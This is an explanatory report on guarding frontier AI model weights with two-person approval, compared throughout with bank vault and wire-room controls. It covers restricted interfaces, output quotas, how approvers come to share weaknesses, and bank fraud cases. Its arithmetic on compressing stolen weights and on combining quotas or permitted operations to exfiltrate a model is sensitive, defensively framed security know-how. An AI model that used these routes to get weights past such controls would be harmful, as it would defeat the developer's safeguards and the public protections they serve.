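# Multi-party authorization for access to frontier model weights: lessons from bank dual control

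## Model weights and bank dual control: the basic ideas

Under multi-party authorization, a computer system runs an action only after one or more people other than the requester approve it. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, use it to guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Banks have long applied the same idea, which they call dual control or joint custody, to vaults and payments. Two people hold separate keys, codes or credentials, so neither can reach a protected item alone.

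### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a copy

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. On disk they are ordinary data, which OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". A 2024 study on securing weights by the research organization RAND puts the size of these files in the terabytes for frontier models.

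Model weights are attractive to steal because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model costs an estimated half a cent or less. These figures are more than two years old, but a thief still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work out from the weights themselves. With both, the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

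A developer that serves a model from its own machines can patch it for everyone at once or switch it off, but it can't do either to a copy on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded weights that a developer published on purpose, no method exists for rolling back all the copies. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, there are fewer copies, but the developer has no more control over them. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A control against exfiltration (the unauthorized copying of weights out of the systems that hold them) therefore has to work beforehand, because detecting the copying afterward may help investigators find the thief but does not undo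 the theft.

### Who needs the weights

Storing model weights in an offline safe would solve the theft problem but make the model useless. OpenAI contrasts weights with two other valuable digital secrets that can be kept offline, the root keys used to authenticate secure websites and the "cold wallets" that hold cryptocurrency. Weights have to be online for almost all their uses, and a machine has to decrypt them before it can use them.

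Several kinds of work depend on the file. Training programs read and rewrite it on research clusters. Serving programs load a finished version to answer users' requests (inference). Researchers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, or examine its internals to learn how it computes its answers. Operations engineers maintain the storage and machines, and may need to move or restore the files. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, contrasts how exposed the weights are during training and serving. Training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters whose configuration the operator controls tightly. Serving is the most routine use of the weights, and it spreads them across rented chips, shared datacenters and many locations, with the same file unchanged over millions of requests.

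*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, lists training, inference, fine-tuning and research on model internals as work in which systems need direct access to weights. The people who start those systems mostly don't need that access themselves. RAND observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface in front of the weights. A researcher can then launch an experiment, or a customer can send a question, without being able to copy the file.

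The smaller group of people who still have a real need for closer access are a serious part of the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders, people with legitimate access to an organization's premises, systems or information, among the most significant risks for weight theft. Its example is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. The engineer took documents and designs rather than weights, but someone the company had already given access could steal weights in much the same way.

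### Dual control at the vault

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency that insures bank deposits and examines banks, gives the standard definition of joint custody in *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of its examiners' manual. Two or more people are "equally accountable for the physical protection of items or records". Each controls a separate key, or a separate part of a combination or password, so no one can open the vault, file or storage device alone. The bank must assign these duties clearly and tell the affected employees about them.

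A bank branch might keep its reserve cash in a vault that opens only with both a key and a combination. The head teller holds the key, and the operations officer knows the combination. Both are needed to open the vault, and neither reports to the other.

The FDIC's list of items that belong under joint custody includes cash, negotiable collateral, certificated securities and trust assets. It also includes reserve supplies of official checks and unissued debit cards, credit cards and traveler's checks, which have little value until they are issued. A person alone with a box of blank checks can do a lot of damage by filling them in. Spare keys and combinations are on the list too, including those to night depositories, cash machines and tellers' drawers.

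The FDIC wants the opposite arrangement for a teller's working cash. Each teller gets one drawer and sole access to it, because if cash goes missing from a shared drawer, the bank can't tell who is responsible. Dual control therefore suits the reserve stock, which staff rarely access and whose loss would hurt the bank most, but not everything a bank owns.

According to the manual, if both custodians guard their part carefully, "only collusion can bypass this control feature". Collusion means deliberate cooperation between the people whose separate consent the control requires. But if the operations officer leaves the combination on a card in a desk drawer, the head teller no longer needs an accomplice, and the lock looks the same as before. The claim also covers only people who come in through the door, so it gives no assurance about a burglar with a drill.

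### Four things that are not dual control

Dual control is most often confused with segregation of duties, which splits the steps of a process among people so that no one carries a transaction from start to finish. In the FDIC manual's example, a loan officer may make a loan, disburse the money or accept the repayments, but should not do more than one of these. The manual somewhat blurs the distinction by also describing segregation as any case in which a transaction takes two or more people to complete, which would cover the vault as well. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), an answer on a website for bank staff, draws a clearer distinction, in which dual control requires two people for one act of access and segregation gives different people different parts of a transaction. At the branch, splitting the key and the combination between two employees is dual control. Having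 a third employee, who can never enter the vault, check the cash count against the ledger is segregation of duties. That check may reveal a theft afterwards, but it would not have prevented anyone from opening the vault.

Requiring a second person to be present protects less than requiring two people to open the lock. Suppose the head teller has both the key and the combination, and bank policy says a colleague must come along. The colleague is only a witness, and the head teller can still open the lock alone. BankersOnline reports that Susann Kunz, a bank consultant, opposes such "dual presence" at cash machines because, in her view, it protects neither the institution nor its employees. A witness still has some use as an addition to dual control. Thiergart and colleagues ask for two authorized people in the most protected rooms at all times and, as a separate requirement, two people's authorization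 for critical operations on the weights.

Banks use a different pattern for payments, called maker-checker. When a customer asks the bank to wire $5 million, a clerk enters the amount and the beneficiary, and a supervisor reads the order and releases it. A wrongly released wire is like a leaked file because settlement on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, is immediate, final and irrevocable, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025). The FDIC tells examiners to check that different people originate and approve payment orders. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, the equivalent guide from the US regulator of credit unions, extends this separation to the people who reconcile the accounts afterwards.

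Maker-checker is a form of segregation of duties that blocks the last step until a second person approves it. The clerk proposes a wire and the supervisor judges it, so their roles are unequal, unlike those of the two custodians at the vault. The supervisor also approves only one sum to one payee, whereas the custodians open up everything in the vault. The scheme depends on the software treating the clerk and the supervisor as two people, and a clerk with two user names could enter the wire under one and release it under the other. Both regulators therefore have examiners check that nobody holds a second set of credentials.

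In computing, multi-factor login is the most important control to distinguish from dual control. It requires two proofs, such as a password and a code from a phone, but both come from one person. Similarly, if a bank's head teller holds both the key and the combination to the vault, a stranger who has stolen only the key cannot open it, but the head teller can open it alone.

Barrett, Joyner and colleagues make the same comparison for software in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on building secure systems. One safeguard asks requesters to confirm a risky action on their own, specially secured phones. This helps when an attacker has taken over many of the company's computers, because the attacker does not control the phones. Used alone, it offers no protection against insiders, who will confirm their own requests. Approval by a second person stops a lone insider or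 an attacker who controls one workstation, but it can fail if the attacker also controls the approver's workstation. The chapter recommends combining the two safeguards.

### The software form

Banks have built two-person rules into their software. The FDIC describes automated holds on dormant accounts, which let a teller open the record but block any transaction until a second person approves it. It says changes to master files should also require action by two authorized people. According to the FDIC, examiners generally consider well-designed automated controls superior to manual ones. This seems plausible, since software does not skip the second approval when the bank is busy.

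The wording for model weights comes from NIST, the US standards body. Its rule on "dual authorization" requires two authorized individuals to approve a command before it executes. Thiergart and colleagues carry the rule over into their draft and name two ways to enforce it. One is split knowledge, which is the more similar of the two to dual control of a bank vault. Each custodian holds part of a cryptographic key, and they must combine the parts to unlock the protected material. Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method that OpenAI mentions in connection with website root keys, divides a secret into shares that several holders must combine to rebuild it.

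The other way is a multi-party authorization workflow, which is more like the wire room. One person makes a request, another approves it, and software checks that both have done so before it acts. Neither person holds half of a key or combination. The protection depends on the software blocking requests that lack approval, and therefore on whoever can change that software. Developers use different names for such rules; Anthropic's is "two-party control".

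### One request from start to finish

A researcher who wants to fine-tune an unreleased model needs access to the storage area that holds its weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, the system the company used for such requests at the time. By default, the researcher has no access. Google Cloud describes the same default for Google's own personnel, who cannot reach customer data until another individual approves.

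The researcher logs in with two factors, and OpenAI's identity system also checks for anomalous logins. This step, called authentication, establishes only who is asking.

The researcher then requests access and gives a reason. To make the request, they search for the storage area and pick a role that grants access to it. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest narrow roles at this point, so that people would not choose broad ones for convenience. The reason works best if a machine can check it. Barrett and colleagues tie access to a bug number, ticket or case, and have the system check that the ticket is real and fits the data requested. The system could not check a free-text reason such as "needed for research" in this way, so it would accept that reason every time.

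AccessManager then sends the request to the approvers named in a written policy for that resource. Storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval, although OpenAI's post doesn't say how many approvers there are or what positions they hold. The supervisor in the wire room sees a payee and a sum, but the approver here sees a name, a role and a reason, and has to guess what the researcher will do once inside. Barrett and colleagues prefer that the second person approve one small, defined operation ("start this fine-tuning job") rather than general access, because that person then knows precisely what they are authorizing.

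After approval, the system grants access for a limited time, and it should log the request, the reason, the approvers and the researcher's later actions. The quality of that log depends on the kind of access. An auditor can learn a good deal from a record that a named person ran a named command, but very little from a record that the person opened an interactive session, in which they could type anything. Tools exist for recording such sessions, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of them.

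Unless the researcher renews the grant, they lose access when it expires. Expiry doesn't delete any copy they made while they had access, so OpenAI also blocks network traffic from its research environment to any destination outside a short approved list.

This sequence suits programs less well, because a serving system cannot wait for a manager's approval each time it loads the weights. People can approve the code instead. OpenAI requires multi-party approval before anyone merges changes into the code that runs its infrastructure, and Thiergart and colleagues propose letting only tested and signed code run next to the weights. Google Cloud also lets customers appoint a program or an AI agent as an approver, which checks the ticket and approves the request by itself. This may be a sensible way to clear routine requests, but it does not involve a second person.

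A developer that has built all of this still has five things to decide:

- Who may approve, given that a friend, a subordinate or a program may not be independent of the requester?
- How many people must approve, and out of how large a pool?
- Who controls the approval system, when anyone able to edit the list of approvers could add themselves to it?
- What happens in an emergency, if the service is failing and no approver answers?
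- How can the developer keep approval from becoming a formality, in which people click "yes" without the time, knowledge or freedom to refuse?

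## What needs approval, and where the bank comparison breaks down

A developer can't settle any of these five points before it knows which actions need a second person's approval. The simplest argument for borrowing from banks suggests that anything touching the weights does:

1. Frontier model weights are very valuable.
2. One insider, acting alone, could take them.
3. Theft becomes harder when a second person has to consent.
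4. So weights need dual control.

The first premise is easy to accept, except for models whose developers have published the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file gains nothing. For other models, it probably understates the case for protection. A bank that sends a fraudulent wire mostly bears the loss itself, and FDIC examiners consider whether the bank's insurance is adequate for the size of its transactions. If a thief uses a stolen model to attack other people, those people bear much of the harm. RAND accordingly treats public security, as well as commercial interest, as a reason to protect weights.

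Whether one insider could take the weights depends on how the developer has built its systems. Nobody can memorize a terabyte, so the insider needs permission to read the file and a way to get the data out. RAND found in 2024 that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying model internals, gave users full access to the weights. A developer can change this. The comparison with a vault is misleading here because a bank must let somebody carry cash out before it is useful, whereas weights can be used for nearly every purpose without leaving the machines that hold them.

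On the third premise, the FDIC manual states that the possibility of fraud "diminishes significantly" when two or more people process a transaction. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a thief must recruit or deceive a second person. Thiergart and colleagues add that private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries, which makes a check on any single person more valuable.

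Requiring a second person's approval doesn't stop a burglar who drills into the vault, or an attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving software, because neither one requests access. The approver must also be able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position in the file. Each use looks trivial, but repeating it enough times extracts the whole model, and an approver who allowed the code once has allowed every later use.

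The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a developer should first minimize the number of actions that would let one person take the weights, then require dual control for those that remain.

### Cash, payments and keys

Banks put several kinds of asset under two-person rules, and these differ a good deal in what happens after a theft.

| Asset | Does theft leave the original in place? | Does a count reveal the loss? | Can the owner reverse it? | How often does legitimate use occur? |
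|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault cash | No | Yes | Sometimes, if police recover the cash | Occasionally, by people |
| Outgoing payment | No, the balance falls | Yes, when staff reconcile the accounts | Not on Fedwire | Often, one order at a time |
| Payment-system key | Yes | No | The bank can replace the key, but can't undo past misuse | Constantly, by machines |
| Model weights | Yes | No | No | Constantly, by machines, and regularly in research |

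Cash is the worst match for model weights, because a thief can copy weights and leave every file in place, so counting the files would not reveal the theft. A bank can discover missing cash by counting it, even if two vault custodians colluded to take it. The FDIC calls random audits of tellers' drawers a fundamental control, and it also tells banks to number official checks in sequence so that a gap reveals a missing one.

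A developer can get a weak substitute for serial numbers by marking its copies. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a signature in a model's weights that recorded when and where a copy originated. The signature survived further training, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. It would help an owner who found the stolen model, but if the thief kept the model private, the owner would have nothing to examine.

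An outgoing wire is a closer comparison to weight access because the bank can't take it back. Besides the supervisor's approval, the FDIC lists other defenses for the wire room, including dollar limits for the staff who enter or approve instructions, restrictions on the time of day and the beneficiary's country, and special procedures for new beneficiaries. Fedwire itself accepts no single payment of a billion dollars or more. These controls limit how much the bank can lose from one approval, even if the supervisor is careless or corrupt. But a lab can lose an entire model from one mistaken approval if it gives a researcher unrestricted read access.

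The closest match in banking to model weights is the cryptographic key, a short secret number that payment systems use to check card PINs or to prove that a message came from a particular bank. A thief can copy a key and leave the original working. Machines use the key all day without anyone approving each use, because it sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that computes with the key but does not output it. People need to act together only for rare jobs, such as loading or replacing a key. RAND proposes similar devices for weights, citing a related precedent, the root keys of secure websites. The device would run and fine-tune the model but could not release the weights file. RAND knew of no working example in 2024 and left many engineering questions open.

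Model weights differ from a bank's cryptographic keys in both how they can be misused and how large they are. A bank can replace a stolen key and have other systems reject the old one, but a thief can run stolen weights on their own machines without any other system accepting them. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper, while frontier weights fill terabytes and take time to send. Limiting outgoing data could therefore be very useful for protecting weights, though it is useless for protecting a key.

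### Actions a developer could gate

RAND uses the term "sensitive interactions" for direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, or to code and settings that affect their security. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organization to draw up its own list, with emphasis on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. Five actions are obvious candidates, and they call for different banking precedents:

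- *Reading the raw weights.* This resembles entry to the vault, except that nobody can see what the visitor carries out. Anyone who can read the file can copy it, so a developer does better to remove this access from most staff than to put an approval in front of it.
- *Copying the full weights*, for example to equip a new datacenter. The request has a destination and a number of copies, much as a wire has a payee and a sum, and it is rare enough for senior people to examine. Maker-checker fits well, and RAND wants several people to approve every such copy.
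- *Running arbitrary code beside the weights.* Banks offer no good precedent. It is like letting a contractor work in the vault with a closed toolbox: the approver can ask what the tools are for, but will struggle to verify the answer. Limiting what can leave the vault is more reliable.
- *Changing the code that serves or guards the weights.* The precedent is the two-person rule for changes to a bank's master files. One bad change could open a route that later thefts use without any further request. Such changes can usually wait for a careful review.
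- *Releasing decryption keys.* RAND asks developers to encrypt stored weights even at its lowest security level, so a thief with the encrypted file still needs the key. The key is small enough to slip through any practical limit on outgoing data. Joint custody fits here, and the developer can split the key between custodians.

The list leaves out ordinary inference because human approvers could not keep up with it. Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users for a service like GPT-4. If each user sent one request a day and an approver spent ten seconds on each request, the checks would take about 278,000 hours a day, or a full working day for some 35,000 people. The model also uses its weights far more often than once per request, because it needs them for every token it produces.

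The approvers would also have very little to judge. A request for a poem and a request for a tax calculation run through the same serving code, and neither gives its sender a copy of the weights. The review before that code goes live is the place to catch any flaw that could leak them. Some customers may send huge numbers of questions to train an imitation of the model. For this, RAND proposes automated monitoring across many requests, which can detect a pattern that no approver would notice in a single one.

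### RAND's three restricted interfaces

For research and other flexible work, RAND would stop even authorized users from reading the weights directly. Starting at the third of its five security levels, all access to any copy must go through a restricted interface. RAND describes three kinds of interface, which a security team may reject or add to.

The most restrictive option offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For serving, the function takes in text and returns the model's next token, or its scores for the possible tokens. For fine-tuning, RAND sketches two functions. One runs the model forward, taking an input as numbers and returning the final layer's output. The other runs it backward, taking numbers that show how that output should change and returning the matching numbers for the input. The researcher can use both without seeing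 the weight file. Wire rooms use templates for recurring payments in a similar way. The bank sets the payee in advance, so a clerk can't redirect the money.

Certifying a function is difficult. RAND warns that checking for code that copies the weights outright isn't enough, because an engineer can also recover them from many small answers. For example, a function can leak weights if it lets users choose any measure of the model's error and returns the result. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each permitted. They report that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent such attacks.

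In an output-limited environment, by contrast, researchers may run any code they like next to the weights, but only a small amount of data can come out. RAND describes a server with one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. The security team no longer has to predict every program that could steal the weights, because the limit applies to all programs. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a datacenter, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

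The third interface is an isolated network. Engineers work in a closed room on computers with no outside connections, where they can use the weights freely and look at as much output as they want. Guards stop people from bringing phones, drives and other electronics in or out. This protects the weights because a person can carry out very little in memory or on paper. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but notes that it costs more, is harder to scale, and may get more difficult as digital devices become easier to hide.

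All three make a mistaken approval less dangerous. If an approver grants raw read access and misjudges the researcher's honesty or the security of the researcher's computer, the entire model could be stolen. With a small output quota, the same mistakes would expose only a small part of it. RAND is not sure that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of meaningful use to a thief, though it cautions that this could change.

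Thiergart and colleagues would combine two of the approaches for the most sensitive models. In addition to their signed-code rule, they would forbid interactive programming beside the weights and use hardware to limit how much data can leave. Researchers could still experiment freely on parts of the internal network that don't hold the weights. The restrictions would slow work down, because even a one-line change to code that touches the weights would have to be tested first.

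### How much a quota lets through

RAND's example of the output-limited environment gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and caps the number of accounts at 50. The example assumes a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model, a size that some frontier models had already reached or passed in 2024.

The thief can shrink the terabyte file before sending it out. If each weight takes up 16 bits, rounding it to 4 bits cuts the file to 250 GB, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently. One researcher sending out 1 GB a month would need almost 21 years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Fifty accounts sending 1 GB each per month would finish in five months.

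Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire for five months, but one attacker who had taken over all fifty accounts would not need their cooperation, and each account would stay within its approved allowance. Requiring a second person to approve each account does little against this attacker, so the protection has to come from a limit on the total across all accounts.

RAND also suggests a total, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year across all users. It offers these numbers as separate illustrations, and they do not fit together:

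| Limit | Data out per year | Time to send out 250 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One connection at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 71 years |
| One researcher's quota | 12 GB | 21 years |
| Fifty researchers' quotas | 600 GB | 5 months |
| 1 percent of a 1 TB model, in total | 10 GB | 25 years |

One researcher's full quota exceeds the annual cap, and fifty full quotas come to 60 times the cap. A developer that adopted the quotas and the account ceiling without the annual cap would have a much weaker control than one would expect from the 1 percent figure.

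Under the total cap, each of the fifty researchers would get about 17 MB a month, which may be workable. RAND estimates that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second, which comes to roughly 7 MB over a 160-hour working month. The cap therefore leaves enough room for results that people read themselves, but not for large recordings of a model's internal activity, which researchers would have to analyze inside the environment.

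The 250 GB figure may also overstate how much data a thief must send out. A thief might need only part of the model, and better compression methods might be found, so RAND advises assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the file size. For the 1 TB model, that means 100 GB or less, which fifty accounts could send out in two months. Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, partly because a thief can accept more work afterwards to restore the model. At a factor of 100, the stolen file would be 10 GB, which is one year's output under the 1 percent cap and well under one month's output under the fifty quotas.

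The evidence for the high end of that range is thin. The result with little loss comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by frontier standards. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent after about tenfold compression, though the two experiments differed in more than model size. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. Their paper gives good reason to treat RAND's tenfold margin as a minimum, but it doesn't show that a thief could compress a frontier model to 10 GB and keep its frontier-level performance.

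Output limits are much harder to apply to a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB. At that rate, 100 million users receive 3 TB a day, three times the size of RAND's example model. RAND nevertheless suggests a hardware limit at its fourth security level on all data leaving a protected installation, such as 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, this is 50 GB a year, enough for the text of about 4,600 such users.

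*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial solution. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could tighten the limit without cutting off as many users. The strongest models might send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary. They concede that their cap works only while the protected models are much larger than the outputs people need from them, and ask for other controls where this doesn't hold.

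Some experts RAND interviewed called output limits an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought the limits would be ineffective and severely harm that work. The arithmetic suggests that their practicality depends on how the model is used. For fifty researchers, a strict cap on total output looks workable and would slow a thief by years. For a mass-market service, the developer has to rely mainly on reviewed functions, which requires careful approval of every change to the code behind them.

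## When an approver counts as independent

A second person who reviews such a change, or any other request, adds protection only if they can still refuse when the requester is dishonest, mistaken or under an intruder's control. The approver is independent to the extent that whatever made the requester fail leaves the approver unaffected. Four kinds of tie can defeat this:

- *Reporting line.* One of the two manages the other, or one boss sets both people's pay and duties and can press both to go along.
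- *Incentives.* Both gain from the same outcome, such as an early launch or a bribe.
- *Information.* The approver knows only what the requester has told them, or knows too little about the work to judge it.
- *Devices and credentials.* One intruder can act as both people, for instance because they share a computer or because one login can both make and approve a request.

Two approvers can be independent in one way and closely tied in others. Suppose two engineers have their own laptops and passwords but report to the same manager and earn a bonus if the same model ships on time. The second engineer also knows only what the first has said about the request. A thief who hacks one laptop still can't approve his own request, but a manager who wants the weights copied tonight, against policy, can probably get both engineers to sign off.

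### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose at any given time there is a one in 100 chance that someone has bribed, coerced or hacked the requester, and the same chance for the approver. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of compromises hit both people together, perhaps because an intruder has taken over the system that manages everyone's passwords. The chance of a shared compromise is then 0.1 percent. Each person also has a 0.9 percent chance of being compromised separately, and this happens to both 0.9 percent × 0.9 percent = 0.0081 percent of the time. The chance that both are compromised is therefore about 0.11 percent, eleven times as high as before.

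| Share of compromises that hit both people | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

In the 10 percent case, the shared cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the joint failures. Adding a third approver exposed to the same cause would lower the joint failure rate only to about 0.10 percent, so the developer would gain far more by removing that cause.

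The 1 percent figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that compromises happen by chance. A thief who knows that he needs two people will target both, so the real chance of joint failure may be well above 0.01 percent even if the two share no weakness. This is harder for the thief if the system picks the approver only after the request arrives.

### Payment-card and bank rules

Companies that process payment-card PINs split their cryptographic keys among several custodians, and the industry has an unusually exact rule about whom those custodians report to. According to Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, a copy of the industry's rules on a compliance website, custodians who together hold enough shares to form a key must not all report directly to the same person. A manager and their direct reports also must not hold enough shares between them to form a key.

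For example, a company might have five custodians, any three of whom can form the key. If three of them report to one manager, the company breaks the rule. If two report to Alice, two to Bob and one to Carol, it complies. But if Alice takes over the fifth share, she and her two reports hold three shares, and the company breaks the rule again.

The rule also bars anyone from becoming custodian of a share if that share, together with others they hold or used to hold, would be enough to form the key. Counting past shares is sensible because a former custodian may have kept a copy.

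Assessors compare the list of custodians with the organization chart to check that they follow the rule against sharing a manager. An AI developer could have software do the same and reject an approval from anyone who shares a manager with the requester. But the rule covers only direct reporting, so two custodians under different managers pass even if both managers report to the same director. The chart also doesn't show friendships or shared bonuses.

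Organizations too small to comply get an exception. Their custodians must not report to one another, must be trained not to share their part of the key with their manager, and must sign an agreement attesting to this. They also learn how to report violations. A small AI company might need a similar exception, but the exception is a weaker safeguard because it relies on employees being willing to refuse their manager.

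The card industry's definition of dual control, which Securitm also reproduces, requires that no single person can access or use another's password, PIN or key. This rules out more than shared logins, because an administrator who can reset the approver's password and log in with the new one can also use the approver's credentials.

The closest rules on incentives and information concern bank boards. Under the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021), a director with a potential conflict of interest should disclose it and abstain from the vote. The audit committee should consist only of outside directors, and it can hire the internal auditors, evaluate them and set their pay. When directors lack the knowledge to examine the bank, the manual encourages them to employ a specialist. These rules address much larger decisions than one access request, but they carry over fairly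 directly. People who stand to gain from a request shouldn't approve it, and the requester shouldn't control the approver's pay.

### Bangladesh Bank and Punjab National Bank

In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. They used fraudulent messages on Swift, a network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. Swift warned its customers that attackers had obtained valid credentials of operators authorized to create, approve and submit messages. The financial news site Finextra connects this warning to the theft.

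Independent credentials were missing. The thieves could act in the operators' names, so it would not have mattered if the operators had reported to different managers or had no interest in one another's success. Swift's description fits either a single login with all three powers or several stolen logins with one power each. If it was a single login, the software should refuse any approval from the login that created the message. If there were several, it should require confirmation on the specially secured phones that Barrett and colleagues recommend.

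The alleged problem at Punjab National Bank, a large state-controlled lender in India, was collusion. In *RBI’s statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India put the sum involved at $1.77 billion and blamed misconduct by "one or more employees" and failed internal controls. Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) reports the bank's allegation that a handful of staff at one Mumbai branch issued fake bank guarantees over several years, and that two jewellery groups used them to raise credit abroad. An investigator quoted by Astro Awani counted at least 150 fraudulent guarantees in seven years.

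If the allegation is right, the staff involved lacked independent incentives, so a control that relied on one of them to stop another was worthless. They also worked in the same branch. The bank's internal software was also not connected to Swift, so employees had to record each Swift transaction by hand. According to investigators' documents, a deputy manager at the branch didn't do this. An honest colleague who checked the bank's books would therefore have found nothing wrong.

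Asia Times reports that the bank's own investigation found failings by 54 officials, from clerks and auditors to heads of regional offices. Investigators had charged eight of them. A small group may have colluded, but the fraud also depended on lapses by dozens of officials who had not been accused of taking part.

For model weights, the approver's information should come from a source the requester can't edit. If a researcher asks to copy one test model, the approver should see the file's name and size as the storage system reports them, and the log should record the copy whether or not the researcher mentions it.

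### Rotation and enforced absence

The deputy manager worked at the same branch from 2010 to 2017, although the bank normally rotated its staff. Majumdar (2018) reports in a newspaper column, *Intolerance for misconduct*, that he also held the same position throughout. Rotation can break up a corrupt pair that an organization chart would not reveal, because a thief who has recruited the usual approver then needs approval from someone else.

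NIST's guidance on dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests that organizations consider rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion, but it doesn't specify how or how often. The FDIC's more detailed advice to banks is that auditors and senior officers should plan rotations without telling the affected staff in advance. Notice could give a corrupt pair time to alter their records. The FDIC also says each rotation should last long enough for errors or fraud to come to light.

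The FDIC also recommends that every officer and employee spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, on vacation or in another role. Most embezzlers have to be present to alter records and answer awkward questions, so an absence can expose them. This works only if someone else does the absent person's job. The FDIC advises banks to consider suspending computer access during long absences, or at least to monitor remote logins, since an employee could otherwise continue the fraud remotely.

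Enforced absence is less useful against weight theft than against embezzlement, because an embezzler has to keep hiding the missing money, while a thief who has copied the weights has no cover-up to maintain. It could still expose a slow theft, such as one in which a researcher sends out a little of the model each month and a friend approves every request. While the friend is away, a substitute approver might ask why the researcher's experiment is still running. To deter a theft that takes minutes, the developer needs to rotate approvers so that the thief can't be sure who will receive the request.

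Rotation can also leave approvers with too little knowledge of the work they review. Punjab National Bank used 18 external audit firms over seven years, and Onmanorama (2018) reported that none of them could study the bank's operations for long, even though they exchanged notes. An approver new to a research team may similarly fail to notice that a request is odd when a regular approver would. A developer can reduce this problem by rotating among people who already understand the work.

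Rotation also works better with approval software than with split keys. Removing someone from a list of approvers ends their power to approve, but a custodian who hands over a key share may remember it or have kept a copy. Each new custodian therefore adds a person who might have a copy, unless the developer also creates new shares and invalidates the old ones.

### Experiments on the four-eyes principle

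Economists call the requirement for a second person's consent the four-eyes principle, and several have tested in the laboratory whether it reduces corruption. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game for real money. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then decide whether to return the favor. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16, and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity. The same people played together for ten rounds.

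In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. If they disagreed twice, they could chat for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so one honest official could block any deal.

With a single official, 25 percent of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47 percent succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they split it. If the two had each decided independently at the single official's rate, only about 6 percent would have succeeded. Schikora attributes the increase to pairs being better at pursuing long-term profit, which in this game meant returning favors so that the bribes kept coming. Each version of the game had only 12 to 24 groups, but the increases were statistically significant.

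The chat may have mattered a great deal. Horten (2018) tested its effect with 177 people in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student paper from the University of Passau. A firm could offer two officials a bribe, which succeeded only if both accepted.

| | No chat | 30-second chat |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who accepted an offered bribe | 50% | 52% |
| Both accepted, if decisions were independent | 25% | 27% |
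| Both accepted, as observed | 25% | 41% |
| Both refused, as observed | 25% | 38% |

Without a chat, the officials behaved exactly as the multiplication rule predicts. With a chat, individuals were hardly more willing to take a bribe, but they agreed with each other much more often. This weakened the two-person rule, which relies on one official refusing when the other accepts. At least one official blocked the bribe 75 percent of the time without the chat and 59 percent of the time with it. This was a small student project whose participants played for snacks and drinks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

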